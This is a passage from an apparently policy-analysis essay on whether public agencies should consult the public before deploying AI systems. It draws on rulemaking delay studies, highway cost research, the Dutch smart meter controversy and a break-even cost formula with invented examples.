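The Interior Department's rules took longer to make, but the number it issued each year rose by more than half. Only 17 rules, under 1 per cent, took five years or longer. The airport scanner rule took almost three years from proposal to final text, which would have put it among the slowest 3 per cent of Interior's rules.

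Interior took comments on these rules in both periods, so asking the public need not take long. Agencies later had to give much fuller reasons for their decisions. In 1959 the Park Service could finish a rule by stating that it had considered all relevant matters, without saying what they were. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House. Fuller replies take longer to write, but people who objected to the 1986 rule could find out why the agency had decided against them.

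A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the extra demands caused the delay, because the department's work changed too. From 1974 the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect as endangered, and it finished fewer than 60 per cent of those rules within a year, compared with almost all of its other rules. The measured time also starts only when the department publishes a proposal, so the comparison leaves out the work beforehand and any rule that officials never proposed because they dreaded the process.

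Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that nothing in Yackee and Yackee's study undermines the ossification claim, and disputed its choice of department and period. The two sides also disagree about how much delay is too much. Yackee and Yackee used a rule of thumb from the ossification literature, under which a system is ossified if most rules take over two years. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* relies on the opinions of people with expertise in each agency's work, many of whom think delay causes serious problems. Experts who want more rules will probably find any process slow, but they also know about the rules that nobody proposed.

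Other studies mostly found that procedures did little to slow rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that most acted in good time. Procedures seemed to speed rules up at first, though the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. An earlier study of 150 environmental rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012).

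For an AI system, a few months is a more realistic estimate of the delay from public participation than several years. Much of that time can also overlap with procurement, which took a year for San Francisco's bus cameras.

### Highways and citizen voice

The most striking evidence on cost comes from the Interstate highways, which make a good test because a mile of Interstate is much the same everywhere. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, found that states spent more than three times as much per new mile in the 1980s as in the 1960s, after adjusting for inflation. Wages, material prices and harder terrain did not explain the increase. Rising incomes and house prices statistically accounted for about half of it.

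Brooks and Liscow suspect that part of the increase in highway costs came from "citizen voice", their term for the laws, court rulings and social movements that gave residents more power over government decisions from the late 1960s. A 1970 law required environmental reviews of projects with significant federal funding, and a 1971 Supreme Court ruling made it easier to challenge agencies in court. Growth in land-use lawsuits accounts for between a quarter and 38 per cent of the cost increase (the 2021 draft gives both figures). Highways were significantly more expensive in richer places only after 1970.

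One example is Interstate 696 in the suburbs of Detroit. The state built one stretch in the 1960s with little opposition. The next stretch would have split a largely Jewish community, and activists fought it for decades. When the state finally built it in the 1980s, it had to sink the road below ground level, cover parts of it with three plazas, add noise walls and footpaths, and hire a rabbi as a consultant. That stretch cost three times as much as the first.

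The meetings and lawsuits cost relatively little. Land, planning and preliminary engineering together never took more than 28 per cent of a year's spending. Most of the extra money probably went on building a different road, and the neighbours benefited. Brooks and Liscow can't say whether the public as a whole gained. The state may have been ignoring real harm to neighbourhoods, or well-connected residents may have got expensive favours. The federal government paid 90 per cent of the bill, so a state had little reason to refuse either kind of request.

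The link with citizen voice is a correlation. Brooks and Liscow counted court cases that contained the words "land use", and much else changed in America around 1970. They described this part of their work as speculative, and the published version, *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), still calls it suggestive.

If the pattern holds for AI, the main expense of consulting the public will be the changes the agency agrees to make. Some changes, such as deleting footage sooner, cost almost nothing, while others, such as hiring more staff, are expensive every year. A city that pays for its own software has more reason than a highway department to consider whether each request is worth the money.

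### The argument that procedure weakens government

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the broadest case against procedure in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He uses "proceduralism" to mean all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past before it can act. Lawyers defend these obstacles as a way to make unelected officials legitimate and protect agencies from capture. Bagley argues that procedures serve both purposes less directly than lawyers assume, and may even weaken legitimacy and make capture worse.

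The best evidence for this view is political. Republicans in Congress who wanted fewer regulations proposed the Regulatory Accountability Act, which would have added steps such as hearings with cross-examination for the most important rules. They probably would not have proposed it if extra steps did not stop agencies from acting. The left opposed the bill, but Bagley complains that it never asked whether existing procedures were already blocking rules on pollution or workers' pay. Writers such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have since taken up the argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center.

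Bagley argues his case but doesn't measure it, and Interior's delay figures give it only modest support. His point about capture is stronger, since businesses do seem to benefit more from written comment than anyone else. He also points out that an agency without legally required procedures still answers to the legislature and the president, and can adopt its own procedures.

Bagley's point about the status quo applies directly to AI. A city that must consult before it buys benefits software, but not before it carries on with an inaccurate paper system, has biased the decision towards keeping paper. But Bagley worries mainly about agencies too weak to protect people from polluters or employers. A police force that buys plate readers gains power over residents, so slowing it down does not obviously harm them.

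### Whether decisions get better

Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, tried to measure what participation achieves. They screened more than 1,800 published case studies and kept 239 about American environmental decisions since 1970, from power plant siting to hunting policy. Researchers read each case and scored it low, medium or high on five goals.

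| Goal | Share of cases that scored high |
|---|---|
| Educating the participants | 77% |
| Improving the quality of the decision | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 61% |
| Bringing public values into the decision | 58% |
| Building trust in the agency | 45% |

These scores cover only the people who took part, and the results for everyone else were much poorer. Participants resembled the wider public in income and education in only about a quarter of cases, and fewer than half of the agencies tried to consult anyone outside the group.

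About half of the cases were negotiations, mediations or other small groups that aimed for agreement. These groups did better than hearings and ordinary meetings on all five goals, but their members were less representative and they were less likely to consult the wider public. Among 73 such groups that settled a conflict, 36 per cent found it possible or easier to do so because some party or issue was left out.

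People left out of negotiations may oppose the result later. The US Environmental Protection Agency once brought businesses, environmental groups and regulators together to write rules on cleaner petrol, and they agreed on a scheme that was probably cheaper than the alternatives. Drivers, who would pay for it, had not taken part, and they were furious when the agency held a hearing in Milwaukee. Near Rochester, New York, an 11-member task force agreed on a plan to control deer. Opponents went to court to delay it, and somebody left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it. A transit agency that settled its camera rules privately with a civil liberties group and a disability group could also face opposition from riders.

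*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* uses the same 239 cases and finds that in most of them the participants improved on the status quo, often by adding information or ideas. This is encouraging, but it comes from a second reading of one set of case studies. The coders also relied on what each case's author chose to report, and the project accepted their coding as consistent if they agreed two-thirds of the time.

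Later research has examined which features of participation matter. *Pathways to Implementation* draws on 307 published cases and finds that participation generally led to stronger environmental protection, especially where people talked intensively and had real power to decide. Across 305 decisions in 22 Western democracies, how much power officials gave participants was also the most consistent predictor of strong protection, even after accounting for what the agency itself had wanted. Intensive discussion helped to protect nature but made no clear difference to rules on environmental health. These findings support Arnstein's view that power matters more than attendance.

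But "strong" here means strict environmental protection, and the participants' own environmental views were another powerful predictor. Giving people power apparently produces more of what those people want. A camera committee of privacy campaigners would write tight limits on footage, and one of bus riders might write loose ones. The research doesn't show which limits would be better, so how the agency chooses the committee matters a great deal.

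Officials chose which decisions to open up and how far, rather than assigning participation at random, and academics chose which cases to write about. Officials who are willing to share power may be better at their jobs in other ways, which would make participation look more useful than it is. It could also look less useful than it is if agencies consult most on their worst disputes. Beierle and Cayford found that their sample leaned somewhat towards successes, though not enough to change their conclusions. The bigger problem for lawmakers is that a requirement would mostly affect agencies that do not want to consult, and these cases provide the least evidence about those agencies.

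It is also unclear whether consultation makes people accept a decision they dislike. Trust was the goal participants reached least often. In England, the exam-grading model's aims had support in consultation, but the results still caused an outcry.

### Asking late: smart meters in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's smart meter plan suffered because the government did not consult the public early enough. The plan began in 2004 as a way to fix billing errors, and energy saving later became one of its main aims. Van Elburg (2011), in *SmartRegions*, describes what happened from inside a Dutch government energy agency. A 2007 bill would have put a smart meter in all 7 million homes and small businesses. The government made the meters compulsory because it thought an unregulated market would reach no more than 30 per cent of customers. Refusing one would have been an economic offence, punishable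 by a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

The meters would have sent electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. The national consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, objected that such frequent readings would show burglars, marketers and the police when people were at home. It commissioned a legal opinion from Tilburg University, *Het wetsvoorstel 'slimme meters'* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2008), which tested the bill against the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The opinion found that saving energy was a legitimate aim, but that the government had not shown that it needed compulsory meters or readings that often to achieve it.

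The lower house passed the bill with conditions in July 2008, but the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer) refused to approve it in 2009, after protests that reached national television. According to a Senate document, the government admitted that its forecast energy saving of 2 per cent was not firm, and a poll found that the public did not support the bill.

The government came back with a voluntary scheme, which both houses had accepted by early 2011. Network companies still had to offer the meters, but a household could now:

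- refuse one and keep its old meter
- have one that sent no automatic readings
- have one that sent readings only on set occasions, such as every two months or when the household moved
- have one that sent full readings

The consumers' association and the privacy campaigners said they were content. Van Elburg blames the two-year delay partly on top-down policymaking and thinks the government could have avoided the upheaval by involving consumer and privacy groups from the start. That is plausible, and a few months of talks would have taken far less time than the delay. But the government might have consulted these groups and still kept the meters compulsory. The final bill also differed from the original in substance, so its success doesn't show that people would have accepted compulsory meters after a better consultation.

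The delay was not necessarily very costly either, because the savings were so uncertain. By the end of 2016 nearly 3 million households had a smart meter, already more than the 30 per cent uptake that the government had estimated without regulation and used to justify compulsion. The comparison is loose because companies had to offer the meters.

Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University criticized the redesign in Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, arguing that the detailed functions should have been off until a household asked for them. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, advised governments to assess privacy first and not to make the meter too smart all at once. They concluded that lawmakers have to choose between a very detailed meter and a compulsory one. An American utility that runs AI on meter readings, as Avista does, faces the same choice,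 although most of its customers already have the meter.

### A break-even test

A simple sum can show when consulting is worth the trouble. An agency should consult when

p × L > C + D

where p is the chance that consulting averts a bad deployment, L is the loss averted, C is the cost of consulting and D is the cost of delay. To find p, multiply the chance that the system is bad by the chance that consulting exposes the problem and the agency acts on it. A terrible system may still have a low p if officials have no intention of listening.

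A hypothetical transit agency wants to use software to redraw its bus timetable, and expects this to save $40,000 a month in fuel and passengers' time. There is a one-in-five chance that the new timetable makes people miss their connections, costing them $60,000 a month. Consulting the public would catch half of such failures, so p, the chance that consultation averts a failure, is 10 per cent. Without consultation, many passengers would complain about a bad timetable, and the agency could restore the old one after two months for $10,000. Averting the failure would therefore save two months of passengers' losses plus the cost of restoring the timetable, or $130,000. Consultation costs $30,000 and takes three months. Since the software works four times in five, the expected cost of the delay is 0.8 × 3 × $40,000, or $96,000.

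In another invented example, a benefits office wants software to decide who qualifies for payments. The chance of a serious fault is again one in five, and consulting again catches half of such faults. The fault wrongly cuts off 1,000 people, and correcting it takes a year and a lawsuit. They eventually get their money back, but each has by then suffered $4,000 of harm from debt, eviction or hunger, and the office has spent $500,000 reassessing cases, for a total loss of $4.5 million. Consulting through a letter to every claimant and a small panel costs $100,000. The software would save $50,000 a month, so a three-month delay costs $120,000.

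The last column of the table adds a backlog. Suppose 2,000 people are waiting for a first decision, the software would end their wait at once, and each month of waiting costs each of them $150. The backlog then adds $300,000 to the monthly cost of delay.

| | Timetable tool | Benefits system | Benefits system with a backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| L | $130,000 | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
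| p × L | $13,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| C | $30,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| D | $96,000 | $120,000 | $840,000 |
| C + D | $126,000 | $220,000 | $940,000 |
| Consult for three months first? | No | Yes | No |

The timetable tool fails the test because the agency can easily undo it. If the agency had dismissed its schedulers and needed two years to go back, the loss would be at least $1.44 million. A tenth of that is $144,000, so consulting would barely be worthwhile. A smaller consultation could also pass. A notice on buses and an online form might cost $5,000 and cause no delay if they ran during the purchase. Even if they caught only a quarter of failures, the expected gain would be $6,500.

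The backlog shows that withholding a useful system can hurt the people whom consultation is meant to protect. The office could launch part of the system while it consults, letting the software approve claims straight away and leaving every refusal to an official. Many people in the queue would get their money, and the software could not wrongly cut anyone off.

A fuller version of the sum would add improvements to good systems on the left-hand side. On the right, it would add the chance that consulting stops a good system, as opposition has kept Waymo out of New York, multiplied by the benefit lost. Privacy and dignity are hard to price, and the sum gives no value to being asked, which is the main reason to consult for anyone persuaded by the argument from consent. The guesses also come from the agency that wants the system. The test is most useful when the two sides differ tenfold, as they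 nearly do for the timetable tool, because then no honest adjustment is likely to change the answer.

### The case for tiers

Tiered requirements, like Atlanta's, set the level of participation in advance for whole classes of system. The best argument for them is that the loss from a bad system varies much more than the cost of consulting about it. In the invented examples, L varies by a factor of 35 and C by a factor of about three. A single rule would either waste months consulting on timetables or allow benefits software through with too little consultation. Residents also have limited time, and they are more likely to miss an important meeting if it is one of fifty.

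Tiers also mean that the official who wants a system doesn't have to estimate p for it. A city could instead ask questions whose answers an outsider can check. Does the software decide what an individual receives, or identify individuals? Can people refuse it? How long would it take to go back to the old way? San Diego's two removals show that a city can switch off even a large camera network, but they came after years of recording, and switching off cameras doesn't undo past police searches.

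Critics can fairly respond that disputes will shift to how systems are classified, as the federal reclassifications and Atlanta's treatment of plate readers suggest. A tiered law therefore needs someone outside the agency who can move a system to a higher tier, which brings back some of the delay that tiers are meant to avoid.

### The case against any requirement

The strongest argument against requiring participation is that bad deployments happen but consultation is a poor way to prevent them. Turnout can be low and organised interests can dominate. The best evidence that participation improves decisions also comes from cases where officials chose it, so a legal duty may produce only meetings that officials ignore.

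On this view, the agency would do more good by spending the money after launch on tests, published error rates, quick appeals and a working off switch, which help everyone affected whether or not they have time for meetings. This argument is very persuasive for the timetable tool. It is weaker for the benefits office, because people whose benefits are cut off can't wait for an appeal, and weaker still for a camera network, because the people it records may never know they have anything to appeal. For those two systems, requiring the agency to consult people before launch looks worth the expense, at least where the agency must also respond to what they say.

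Agencies sometimes consult the public without being required to, so opponents can reply that sensible agencies will consult on such systems anyway. In 1958 the Department of the Interior adopted a policy of inviting comments wherever feasible, although most of its work was arguably exempt from notice-and-comment, as a court later agreed. It went on to make far more rules than before. But the department was under some outside pressure, since the American Bar Association had called on it to follow the procedure and a Senate bill had proposed to end the exemption. Voluntary policies can also be withdrawn. The Department of Health and Human Services dropped its own in 2025, and no law prevented it from doing so.
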